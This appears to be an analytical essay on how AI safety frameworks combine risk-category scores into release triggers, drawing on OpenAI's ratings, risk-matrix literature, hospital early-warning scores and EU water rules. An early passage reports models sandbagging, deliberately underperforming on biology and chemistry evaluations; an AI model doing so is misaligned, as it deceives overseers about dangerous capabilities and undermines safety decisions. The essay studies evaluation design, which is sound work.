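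These bottlenecks could help explain why biology has not reached Critical, but they make it more surprising that biology was the first category to reach High. OpenAI's choice of bar may explain this, because its High tests consist of questions about laboratory work, which models can answer without doing any. Astra passed three of the four tests, and OpenAI thinks two of those may be saturated, meaning that scores would stay level even if the underlying ability improved.

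The remaining explanation is elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. On the test of tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63% when OpenAI counted refusals as failures and 90% when it counted them as successes. The bar is 80%, so whether Astra clears it depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. OpenAI uses the higher figure for its ratings to avoid mistaking a refusal for a lack of ability.

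A model can also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Apollo found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found that GPT-6.2 Astra had improved a lot in biology, where OpenAI had found very little improvement. Thezvi's best guess is that the model sandbagged, but the results could also differ because the evaluators used different tests.

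In cybersecurity, test scores can overstate a model's ability. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known browser flaws, but OpenAI warned that the model may have seen some of them in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one it had memorised. Refusals and sandbagging in biology, combined with memorised answers in cybersecurity, would make Astra's hacking ability look further ahead of its biology ability than it is. They are unlikely to account for the whole difference, because Astra also did much better than Sol on a second version of the benchmark, which OpenAI built from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra also discovered two unknown flaws during that test.

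### The case for one general ability

Scores on AI benchmarks tend to rise together. A model that is better than another at mathematics is usually better at programming and science questions too. Statisticians describe this pattern with a *general factor*, a single hidden quantity that influences every score:

score of model *i* on test *j* = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ × *g*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *g* is the model's general ability, *a* reflects how easy the test is, *b* is how strongly the test score depends on general ability, and *e* is everything specific to that model and that test. If *g* accounts for most of the differences between scores, a developer could learn much of what it needs from *g* alone.

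The Epoch Capabilities Index is a single number that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by placing results from many benchmarks on one scale. OpenAI now has its own version. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra score very close together on OpenAI's version, although several other tests show substantial differences between them. Only Astra is High in self-improvement. Astra may have a particular strength in research that the index averages away, or the two models may have almost the same ability and fall just on either side of OpenAI's threshold.

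GPT-6 Astra's results offer some support for a common cause. Astra improved at hacking and research debugging, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that it could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning. The difficulty of these problems, which the institute measured in minutes, rose from 3.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.9 for Astra, though the institute warned that Astra might have seen some of them before. Such different abilities would be unlikely to jump in the same model by coincidence.

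A general factor can explain most of the variation in a large sample but much less of the variation between neighbouring models. Suppose that, in a sample covering several years of models, general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and the part specific to each test has one of 5. The general factor then explains 10² ÷ (10² + 5²), or 80%, of the variance. Among the leading models of a single year, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points. If the specific part still has one of 5, the general factor explains 3² ÷ (3² + 5²), or about 26%. The share is higher in the first sample because it includes both old, weak models and new, strong ones. A developer with a trigger usually compares a new model with the one it released a few months earlier, so the specific part accounts for more of the difference.

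### How one ability can cross three bars at different times

Even if a single general ability explained performance in every category, the categories could still reach High on different dates, because the developer could set a different bar for each. For example, if every category depended on the same score, which started at 50 and rose by 10 points a year, the categories with lower bars would reach High earlier.

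| Category | Bar for High | Years until it crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 60 | (60 − 50) ÷ 10 = 1.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 66 | (66 − 50) ÷ 10 = 1.6 |
| Self-improvement | 75 | (75 − 50) ÷ 10 = 2.5 |

The capabilities in this example rise exactly together, yet they cross their thresholds over a span of a year and a half. Different crossing dates therefore don't prove that capabilities are rising separately. They do make the two rules trigger at different times, the any-one rule after 1.0 years and the all-together rule after 2.5 years.

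The delay between the rules equals the distance between the lowest and highest bars divided by the speed of progress. Here that is 15 points divided by 10 points a year, or 18 months. If progress doubled to 20 points a year, the delay would shrink to nine months, but it would disappear only if all the bars were equal. The developer sets the bars, so it partly controls how much the choice of rule matters.

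A modest strength in one area can also change the order in which categories cross their bars. If training on checkable tasks put hacking ability 7 points above the general score, cybersecurity would cross its bar after 0.9 years, just before biology.

OpenAI's ratings are consistent with the one-ability account. If a single score determines every rating and the thresholds don't change, models must reach them in a fixed order. All five models in the timeline fit the order of High in biology, High in cybersecurity, Critical in cybersecurity and High in self-improvement. A model rated High in self-improvement but below High in cybersecurity would violate this order, and OpenAI has released none. But this is a weak test, because with only a few models and no independent measure of how high the thresholds are, almost any order in which models first reached them would fit.

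OpenAI reported results on several of the same tests for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Two of these tests show the sharpest contrast, and on neither were results near the maximum score in February. Irregular's CyScenarioBench consists of long attacks with many stages. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its challenges, while Astra solved nine out of ten at least once. ProtocolQA has 108 questions about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. In February, every model that OpenAI compared scored below 42%, the median for scientists with doctorates. In September, Astra scored 41%, or 45% with refusals counted as successes.

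Irregular may have revised its challenges in the meantime, and different conditions could account for a few points on ProtocolQA. Even so, the height of the bars can't easily explain the contrast between the two tests, because the comparison doesn't involve any bars. A single general ability could still fit these results if ProtocolQA responds to it only weakly, meaning that its *b* in the equation is small. But this kind of troubleshooting would then stay nearly level while other abilities rise, which is what OpenAI meant by uneven progress.

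The any-one rule is safer whether capabilities depend on one general ability or on specific abilities as well, but the difference matters for planning. If they depend on one general ability, the first category to cross its threshold helps predict when the others will. In the example, a developer that saw biology cross after a year could expect cybersecurity to cross about seven months later and prepare its security in advance. If specific abilities also matter, cybersecurity might cross much sooner than that, or before biology. A developer could use a general index to decide when to run its next tests, but it would still need to test each category to know whether that category had crossed.

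## Choosing a rule for combining the categories

A developer who tests each of *n* risk categories separately gets *n* scores, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. Each score is on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a more dangerous ability. A combination rule turns the scores into a single yes-or-no decision.

| Rule | The developer must act when |
|---|---|
| Any-one | max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) ≥ *T* |
| All-together | min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) ≥ *T* |
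| At least *k* of *n* | the *k*-th highest score ≥ *T* |
| Weighted average | *w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ ≥ *M* |
| Product | (*s*₁ × … × *s*ₙ)^(1/*n*) ≥ *M* |
| Expected harm | *p*₁*L*₁ + … + *p*ₙ*L*ₙ ≥ *H* |
| Single general trigger | *C* ≥ *C*₀ |

*T* is the threshold for a category, and *M* is the limit on a combined score. The weights *w* are positive and add up to 1. In the expected-harm rule, *p* is the yearly probability that the model leads to a catastrophe in that category, *L* is the loss if it does, and *H* is the limit on the total. *C* is one measurement of the whole model, such as the number of calculations used to train it, and *C*₀ is the limit on *C*.

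The any-one rule is the same as "at least 1 of *n*", and the all-together rule is the same as "*n* of *n*". If each category has its own threshold *T*, as in OpenAI's framework, the any-one rule applies when any category reaches its threshold. The product rule takes the *n*-th root to keep the result between 0 and 100, which makes it a geometric mean.

### Four invented models

Suppose a developer tests four models in four categories. The threshold is 70, and the limit for both the equally weighted average and the product is 55. For expected harm, scores of 75, 60, 40 and 30 correspond to yearly probabilities of catastrophe of 1.0%, 0.5%, 0.2% and 0.1%. Every catastrophe causes the same loss, so the developer can add the probabilities and compare the total with a limit of 1.5%.

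| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 75, 30, 30, 30 | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 40, 40, 40, 40 |
| Any-one | 75, **stop** | 60 | 75, **stop** | 40 |
| All-together | 30 | 60 | 75, **stop** | 40 |
| At least 2 of 4 | 30 | 60 | 75, **stop** | 40 |
| Average | 41.25 | 60, **stop** | 75, **stop** | 40 |
| Product | 37.7 | 60, **stop** | 75, **stop** | 40 |
| Expected harm | 1.3% | 2.0%, **stop** | 4.0%, **stop** | 0.8% |

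The table leaves out training compute because the scores don't determine it. If the developer trained each of the four models with more compute than permitted, a compute trigger would apply to all of them, including D.

The other six rules all stop C and pass D, so the choice between them matters only for A and B. Model A might be excellent at hacking but have no other dangerous ability. Model B is fairly close to the threshold in every category but has crossed none. The any-one rule stops A and passes B, while the average, the product and expected harm do the opposite.

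### What a low score can hide

With an average, low scores in some categories offset a high score in another. Even if A scored 100 in hacking and 30 elsewhere, its average would be 47.5 and the developer could still release it. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. To stop A, the developer would have to put about 56% of the weight on the category where it scores 75. Only one category can have more than half the weight, so a model with a single 75 in any other category would still pass.

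The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes that compare countries, gives an example of the same problem. One country has values of 21, 1, 1 and 1 for inequality, environmental degradation, income per head and unemployment, and another has 6 for all four. Both average 6, although their social conditions are very different.

The OECD points out that weights in an average work as exchange rates between categories, although people usually read them as measures of importance. With weights of 0.4 for biology and 0.2 for cybersecurity, a 20-point fall in the cybersecurity risk score cancels a 10-point rise in the biology risk score. Whoever sets the weights is therefore deciding how large a drop in hacking ability makes up for a given rise in biological risk.

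An average also assumes that the categories don't make each other worse. The handbook cites laboratory experiments in which four air pollutants together did far more damage to plants than the sum of their separate effects. If hacking ability and autonomy reinforce each other similarly, averaging their scores will understate the danger.

The handbook recommends the geometric mean to designers who want less offsetting. For its two countries, the geometric means are 2.14 and 6. But this helps only when a high score is good. On a scale of danger, multiplying the scores makes the offsetting worse. A's geometric mean is 37.7, below its average, and a score of 0 in one category would bring the result to 0 even if the other three were 100. A developer who wants to multiply scores should use safety scores, such as 100 minus the danger score, so that a single 0 forces action. A would still pass, though,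 because its geometric mean for safety is 54.1 and the equivalent minimum is 45.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a tool for collecting evidence under the EU's code of practice for AI that uses a product of this safer kind. The tool multiplies a model's safety score by 100 minus its capability score, and the user chooses how much weight each factor gets. A model that scores 90 for safety and 50 for capability gets 90 if all the weight is on safety, 67 if the weights are equal and 50 if all the weight is on capability. A company could pick the weights after seeing these results, so a rule of this kind has to fix them in advance.

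The tool also has a worst-case setting, which takes the lowest score for each test item. It then averages these scores across a group of items, so many safe answers can still offset a dangerous one.

Some frameworks combine a maximum with an average. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates AI agents that companies build for their own use, an agent leaves the lowest tier if any of its twelve risk dimensions scores 2 or if the average reaches 1.5. This is meant to keep a high score from being "averaged away". But if the scores are whole numbers, the average test has no effect at this boundary, because the average can't reach 1.5 unless at least one dimension scores 2 or more. Anyone who writes a mixed rule should check that some possible model would fail only the average test, as B does in the example.

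### Why ranked levels cannot be averaged

OpenAI's levels are *ordinal*, meaning that they have an order but no defined distances between them. High is above Medium, but not by any set amount. Averaging the levels requires assigning them numbers, as in the calculation that gave GPT-4o a score of 1.25, and the result depends on which numbers one picks.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | High, Low, Low, Low | Medium in all four |
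| Average if Low = 1, Medium = 2, High = 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Average if Low = 1, Medium = 2, High = 10 | 3.25 | 2 |
| Maximum | High | Medium |

Both sets of numbers keep the levels in the right order, so they represent the scale equally well. Yet Y looks more dangerous with one set and X with the other. The highest level is the same with either set, because finding it only requires comparing levels.

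Taking the maximum still requires comparable ranks, meaning that a given level stands for a similar danger in every category. Checking only whether the any-one rule applies requires even less, just a yes or no on whether each category meets its own threshold.

Scoring from 0 to 100 doesn't make an average valid either, because an average needs an *interval scale*, on which ten points mean the same increase in danger everywhere on the scale and in every category. Percentage scores on a hacking test and a biology quiz don't meet this condition. The OECD demonstrates the problem with an index that combines temperature and humidity after dividing each country's figure by the highest one. Over one year, a country's index rises slightly if the temperatures are in Celsius but falls slightly if they are in Fahrenheit.

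Another approach is to rank the models against each other in every category and add up points for their positions. One of the handbook's examples ranks four countries on seven indicators. Country a wins with 13 points, followed by b with 12, c with 11 and d with 6. If the analyst drops d and recounts, c wins with 8 points and a comes last with 6. A trigger based on such rankings could switch on or off because a competitor withdrew a model.

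Engineers have a similar problem with *risk matrices*, grids that rank each hazard by likelihood and by severity. Some organisations multiply the two ranks. Wolters Kluwer, an information company, criticised an example of this in the UK aviation regulator's guidance because the scores imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one.

Multiplying ranks can put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose a probability of 0.1% to 1% has rank 2, a probability of 1% to 10% has rank 3, and a loss of $1 billion to $10 billion has rank 2.

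| | Hazard 1 | Hazard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9% (rank 2) | 1.1% (rank 3) |
| Loss | $9 billion (rank 2) | $1.1 billion (rank 2) |
| Ranks multiplied | 4 | 6 |
| Expected loss | $81 million | $12 million |

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, lists this kind of reversal, called risk inversion, among 24 problems and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can reliably compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They can also give the same rating to very different risks, which Cox calls range compression. Matrices remain popular, and a review in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, covered 30 papers that recommended them as best practice.

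The maximum also has the range-compression problem. It gives A and C the same rating of 75, although C is dangerous in four areas and A in one.

Rules that select one of several ranks are at least easy to check. *RAIL* (2026) describes a program that rates how ready AI systems are for use, from 1 to 9. Ordinary code sets the rating to the lowest of a provisional level and several caps, and records which cap decided the result. Taking the minimum is cautious here because higher ratings are better, whereas on a scale of danger the cautious choice is the maximum. Anyone who borrows a formula from another field should therefore check which end of its scale is bad.

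### Adding categories and gaming the rule

Adding a category can allow the release of a model whose abilities haven't changed. If B scores 30 in a fifth category, its average falls from 60 to 54, below the limit of 55, and its geometric mean falls to 52.2. If C scores 30 in that category, its minimum falls from 75 to 30, so C passes the all-together rule.

This can't happen under the any-one rule, because an extra category can add a trigger but can't remove one. It also can't happen under the expected-harm rule if the limit stays the same. A fifth category with a score of 40 would raise A from 1.3% to 1.5%, which is enough to stop it.

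| Rule | Can a low score offset a high one? | Scale it needs | Effect of an added category | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any-one | No | Yes or no in each category; comparable ranks for an overall level | Can only add triggers | Leave a danger off the list or raise its threshold |
| All-together | Yes, one low score is enough | Yes or no in each category | Can only remove triggers | Add a category in which the model is weak |
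| At least *k* of *n* | Yes, if fewer than *k* scores are high | Yes or no in each category | Can only add triggers if *k* is fixed | Merge two categories so that they count once |
| Weighted average | Yes, at a fixed rate | Shared interval scale | A low score dilutes the result | Choose convenient weights or pad the list |
| Product | Yes, and a zero cancels everything | Scale with a true zero | A low score dilutes the result | Push one score towards zero |
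| Expected harm | Partly, since low risks leave more room under the limit | Probabilities, and losses in one unit | Can only add triggers | Underestimate the probabilities |
| Training compute | Scores play no part | A count of operations | None | Gain ability in ways the count misses |

Splitting a category also changes its weight in an average. If a developer divides cybersecurity into three categories, keeps biology as one and averages all four equally, cybersecurity gets 75% of the weight. The OECD warns that weighting indicators equally is still a choice of weights, and that including indicators which measure nearly the same thing leads to double counting. Under the any-one rule, two overlapping categories may both trigger, but the decision is the same as if only one had.

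### The case for adding up expected harm

Safety commitments exist to prevent harm, and estimates of expected harm measure that harm more directly than test scores do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a *risk threshold* as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might cap how many percentage points a model adds to the probability that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. A capability threshold instead describes what the model can do.

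Koessler and colleagues argue that a company can measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological attacks in the same units, such as expected deaths or dollars, and use those measurements to direct its safety work. A limit set in advance also makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

Model B is the best argument for this rule. Each of its four scores represents half the probability of catastrophe that a score of 75 does, so together they represent twice as much as a single 75. The any-one rule doesn't count this risk because every score is below 70.

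*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to produce the estimates. The analyst divides a risk into scenarios and estimates how often someone starts each one, how likely it is to succeed, and how much harm follows. Multiplying the three gives the expected loss, as in the earlier comparison of High in biology and High in cybersecurity.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this methodology to hacking. Its estimates come from a panel of human experts and, as an experiment, from language models simulating experts. The paper notes that nuclear power and aviation also moved from qualitative to quantitative risk assessment, and suggests that regulators could begin to base risk thresholds on expected harm.

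### The case against it

The main objection is that nobody knows the probabilities well enough. In the example, A would reach the limit if a score of 75 meant a probability of 1.2% instead of 1.0%, and B would pass if a score of 60 meant 0.37% instead of 0.5%. Estimates for AI catastrophes are unlikely to be that precise. Koessler and colleagues note that there is little data from past incidents, and that companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence on potential attackers. Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still described the modelling of these risks as nascent compared with practice in other safety-critical industries.

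The sum also counts any scenario missing from its list as zero. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can fully list the relevant events, because many of the possible harms have neither happened nor been imagined. The any-one rule also misses dangers outside its categories, but it can still catch an unforeseen use of a listed ability because it measures the ability rather than how it is used.

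The rule also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Suppose an analyst breaks a biological attack into five steps and multiplies their probabilities. Halving each probability makes the result 32 times smaller, even though each change could look reasonable on its own. Koessler and colleagues suggest giving the steps to different assessors, bringing in outsiders, or having regulators verify the estimates.

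Even with better estimates, a company would still have to decide how much harm to accept. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, according to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite.

A simple sum also gives ten accidents with ten deaths each the same weight as one accident with 100 deaths, and some regulators reject this. The Dutch nuclear limit is one in 100,000 a year for an accident with ten deaths and one in 10 million a year for an accident with 100 deaths, so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times less likely.

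The disagreement over A and B also depends on how steeply danger rises with the score. Suppose the probabilities for scores of 75, 60, 40 and 30 were 2%, 0.2%, 0.02% and 0.01%. A's total would be 2.03% and B's 0.8%, so the expected-harm rule would stop A and C and pass B, as the any-one rule does. The any-one rule is therefore a good substitute for expected harm if abilities just below the threshold are nearly harmless, but it will miss models like B if danger rises gradually. Finding out which is true requires the same missing probability estimates.

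### Compute, capability or risk

Capability is closer to the harm itself than training compute is, and risk is closer still, but each is also harder to measure. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute to pick out models that need a closer look, and capability as the main trigger for safety measures. Risk would be the ideal basis for decisions, but they think estimates of it are not yet reliable enough. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its levels "risk thresholds", but Koessler and colleagues classify them as capability thresholds because OpenAI defined them by what a model can do.

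The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a rule that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still cites as current. Running at full speed, 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips would take about a year to reach that threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler favour training compute as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training begins and outsiders can verify it. They also consider it hard to evade, because a developer that uses less compute generally gets a weaker model.

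But compute can't replace the category scores. It doesn't show whether a model is dangerous in biology or cybersecurity, and Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could still be dangerous. Improvements made after the main training run can also raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations is below the EU's limit, but an improvement equivalent to five times the compute would make it about as capable as one trained with 4 × 10²⁵. Counting the compute used for the improvement would still leave the model below the limit, because fine-tuning usually takes only about 1% as much compute as the main run.

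*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines loopholes in these limits and recommends closing them. It argues that compute thresholds are still useful because they are an easy way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. A company could use compute in the same way to decide when to run its category tests.

According to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025), companies define capability thresholds so loosely that people can interpret them differently, which could keep the thresholds from working as triggers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI's policy gives a severity but no probability.

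*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises companies and governments on setting numerical and descriptive thresholds, but it doesn't recommend a standard severity scale or definitive likelihoods. A company that used expected harm as its only rule would have to supply most of the numbers for severity and likelihood itself, and it would have an interest in keeping them low.

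Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then make decisions mainly by capability. This is more convincing than using either kind of threshold alone. Checking whether a model solved a task is much easier than checking whether the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 0.3% or 0.6%. Estimating that probability is still worthwhile because it shows whether the company's threshold for one category allows far more risk than its threshold for another.

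### Limiting total harm with an any-one rule

A developer can use expected harm to choose thresholds for the any-one rule. If it accepts a total probability of 1.5% across four categories, it can allow each category a quarter of that, or 0.375%. In the original example, a score of 40 corresponds to a probability of 0.2% and a score of 60 to 0.5%, so a straight line between them puts the new threshold at about 52. The any-one rule then stops A, B and C and passes only D. If the probabilities are right, no model that passes can exceed 1.5% in total.

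This protection would require the developer to stop a model with scores of 55, 30, 30 and 30, even though its total would be only about 0.73%, less than half the limit. Lower thresholds also make it more likely that a test error will trigger the rule.

US regulators moved in the other direction for rocket launches. They used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 they replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million on the total to simplify licensing, as Koessler and colleagues report. Any launch that met the three old limits also meets the new one, because its total can't exceed 90 in a million. The new rule also allows some launches that the old one would have rejected, such as one with risks of 50, 10 and 10 in a million.

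A developer that doesn't want to lower its thresholds can use two tests and act if a model fails either one. A model fails the first test if any category reaches 70, and the second if its total expected harm reaches 1.5%. A fails the first test, B fails the second and C fails both. Low scores in other categories can't offset A's high score, because the first test applies to each category separately.

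The second test depends on uncertain probabilities, so failing only that test could lead to a lighter requirement. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could require a company to notify its board or regulator, or to run more thorough tests with outside evaluators. B would then be examined more closely before release, and a low estimate of total harm could never be enough to clear A for release.

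## What medicine, water regulation and engineering show

British hospitals use two tests much like those suggested for models A and B. Nurses add up a patient's abnormal vital signs, and a separate trigger applies if any one sign is extreme. Hospitals also record which patients later die or collapse, so researchers can count how many emergencies each trigger would have caught and how many extra calls it would have led to. AI developers can't do this for catastrophic risks, because no model has caused a catastrophe of the size OpenAI's framework describes.

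### Hospital early warning scores

The Royal College of Physicians in London published the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) in 2012. A nurse takes seven measurements and scores each one by how far it is from normal.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer, 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
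| Extra oxygen | No | | Yes | |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0, 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |
| Systolic blood pressure | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less, 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50, 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less, 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | | | Responds only to voice or pain, or not at all |

Under the 2012 guidance, the nurse called a doctor if the total reached 5 or if any one measurement scored 3. In either case, the nurse also began checking the patient every hour instead of every 4 to 12 hours.

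Suppose one patient is breathing 26 times a minute and is otherwise normal. The total score is only 3, but the single-sign trigger applies. Another patient has a breathing rate of 22, oxygen saturation of 95%, a temperature of 38.5°C and a pulse of 100. None of these is extreme, but their scores add up to 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5, and the nurse calls a doctor because of the total.

The total had more evidence behind it than the single-sign trigger. NEWS came from an earlier score whose designers wanted the total to predict death within 24 hours. They did not design 3 points from one sign to mean more danger than 3 points spread over several. The group that developed NEWS added the single-sign trigger as a pragmatic judgment.

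### What the single-sign trigger added

Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues (2015), in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important than high scores*, checked that judgment against the records of Portsmouth Hospitals, an NHS trust in southern England. They used 942,887 complete sets of vital signs from 45,678 hospital stays in 2010 and 2011. For each set, they looked at whether the patient died, had a cardiac arrest or unexpectedly went into intensive care within 24 hours.

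The trust was a good place to test the trigger because its staff did not yet use it. The rules required them to call for help only at a total score of 6 or more, so the records show what happened to patients with a single 3 when no one had to respond.

| Vital signs | Call a doctor under the 2012 guidance? | Odds of any of the three outcomes, compared with a total of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total of 5 | Yes | 1.00 |
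| Total of 4, including a single 3 | Yes | 0.54 |
| Total of 4, no single 3 | No | 0.41 |
| Total of 3, from a single 3 | Yes | 0.25 |
| Total of 3, no single 3 | No | 0.20 |

Among patients with the same total, a single 3 made some difference to the risk, but not a statistically significant one. Each extra point on the total roughly doubled the risk. The guidance also seems to have put two groups in the wrong order. It required a call for patients whose only abnormality was a 3, but not for patients whose smaller abnormalities added up to 4, even though the second group had higher odds. The difference in odds was not statistically significant either.

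Jarvis and colleagues then worked out what each rule would have meant for the whole trust. With the total alone, staff would have called a doctor 220 times a day and detected 2.99 of the day's bad outcomes (93.6%). An outcome counted as detected if at least one call would have come in the 24 hours before it. Adding the single-sign trigger would have raised the daily figures to 307 calls and 3.08 detected outcomes (96.3%). Jarvis and colleagues called the 40% increase in work disproportionate to a 3% improvement in detection, and warned that staff who receive too many alarms may stop taking them seriously.

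These figures imply about 74 calls for every outcome detected by the total, but nearly 1,000 extra calls for every additional outcome detected by the single-sign trigger. The trigger looks much better when judged by misses, because it would have cut the share of bad outcomes the hospital missed from 6.4% to 3.7%, or by about two-fifths. Which comparison matters more depends on how bad a missed alarm is compared with a needless call. A doctor called away for nothing leaves other sick patients waiting, so 1,000 extra calls per additional detection are hard for a hospital to justify. If needlessly delaying an AI model cost $100 million and a missed alarm led to a $200 billion catastrophe, the missed alarm would be 2,000 times as costly as the delay. The same trade would then be worth making, provided that the alarm led to action that prevented the catastrophe.

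Staff in the study could call for help whenever they were worried, and they may have worried more about one very abnormal sign than about several mild ones. If so, prompt treatment would have made a single 3 look safer than it was. The data also came from only one trust, and several authors had helped design the earlier score or had a financial interest in the company that made the recording software.

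The researchers suggested moving the single-sign thresholds further from normal, perhaps to the point where the risk matches that of a total of 5, so that hospitals would still respond to extreme signs. A temperature of 35.0°C or less was the only single sign scoring 3 that had a significantly higher risk than a total of 5, and only for cardiac arrest. Three points therefore meant different levels of risk for different signs, the same problem as when a High rating means different things in biology and cybersecurity. The hospital could measure the difference and correct it.

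Their other suggestion was to watch patients with a single 3 more closely without automatically calling a doctor. The current version of the score, NEWS2, keeps the single-3 trigger but requires a response close to this. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a single 3 still requires hourly checks, but the nurse informs the medical team, which decides whether the patient needs more care. At a total of 5, the nurse must request an urgent assessment. The college's *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) rates the risk as "low–medium" for a single 3 and medium for a total of 5 or 6.

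### How far the hospital evidence goes

Not every study favours the total. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* reports that a system of single signs outperformed NEWS, and attributes this partly to a lower activation threshold. A lower threshold would help any rule detect more patients but would usually also trigger more calls, so this result doesn't cleanly compare single signs with totals.

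*Can binary early warning scores perform as well as standard early warning scores* (2015) tested a simpler method, which scores each sign as normal or abnormal and counts the abnormal ones. Only standard NEWS did better. The simpler method might reduce scoring mistakes, but it could also add considerably to the workload. It is the closest medical equivalent to an "at least *k* of *n*" rule, and its performance suggests that a count of yes-or-no answers can keep much of the information in a finer scale.

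Better detection may not save lives, though. A 2021 Cochrane review, which the SEWS paper cites, concluded that warning scores and the emergency teams called in response may make little or no difference to hospital deaths. A trigger's usefulness depends on the response to it, so a developer could have the same problem if it promptly rated a model High but had weak safeguards.

The strongest case for a total score is that hospitals can check it against patient outcomes. At Portsmouth's rate of about 3.2 bad outcomes a day, the 488 days of the study would have included more than 1,500. Hospitals can also test revisions. *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score and the National Early Warning Score 2* tested whether NEWS2 improved on the original, using 251,266 admissions to five hospitals. NEWS2 changed, among other things, how oxygen is scored for patients at risk of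 a particular kind of respiratory failure. Among the 48,898 patients at risk, it was slightly worse than the original at predicting death within 24 hours. Given two randomly chosen sets of vital signs, one followed by death within 24 hours and one not, NEWS2 would score the first higher 86.0% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the original.

OpenAI also revised its thresholds, in 2025, but nobody can compare the two versions in this way. AI measurements are also less stable. A pulse of 131 means the same thing every year, but an AI test may become too easy within months, or its questions may leak into the training data. The seven vital signs all come from one body, where a single illness often disturbs several at once, so a sum of small abnormalities is good evidence of that illness, but moderate scores in hacking and biology need not be signs of a single danger. Because there are no outcomes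 to set the weights, the success of NEWS is a weak argument for adding up AI scores. It is a better argument for having a second test for models that are close to several thresholds, like the patient with a total of 5 and no extreme sign.

### Rivers and lakes judged by their worst element

Under the EU's Water Framework Directive, a law passed in 2000, regulators assess a river or lake on several quality elements, including its plants and animals, chemistry and physical condition. They rate each biological element High (the best), Good, Moderate, Poor or Bad. The element with the worst status sets the overall ecological status, as the European Environment Agency's *Ecological status of surface water bodies* explains. There is no total score, so a river with Poor invertebrates is rated Poor even if its fish and plants are healthy.

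Surface water must also meet chemical standards, and groundwater must meet standards for quantity and chemistry. A body of water that misses any of its standards is not in good status. EEB (2023), a briefing by an environmental campaign group, uses the common name for this principle, "one out, all out". The any-one rule applies the same principle to dangerous capabilities.

The more elements a regulator measures, the more likely clean water is to fail by mistake. Ellis (2007), in *Combining Multiple Quality Elements and Defining Spatial Rules for WFD Classification*, calculated this risk for the Environment Agency, the regulator for England and Wales. He assumed that the regulator must be 95% confident before failing an element, that every element is exactly on the boundary between Good and Moderate, and that the sampling errors are independent.

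| Elements measured | Chance that at least one fails by mistake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 14.3% |
| 4 | 18.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% |

These figures describe the worst case for clean water. If all five elements were two standard errors on the safe side of the boundary, the chance of a mistaken failure would be less than 0.1%. Ellis himself asked how many sites were likely to be exactly borderline. But the Common Implementation Strategy, the joint programme for putting the directive into practice, warned in its guidance of "potentially significant economic consequences of misclassification".

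A regulator can compensate by demanding more confidence for each element. With five elements, testing each at 99% instead of 95% brings the overall risk back down to 5%. But this makes bad water easier to miss. If one element's true value is two standard errors below the boundary, the chance of detecting it falls from 64% to 37%.

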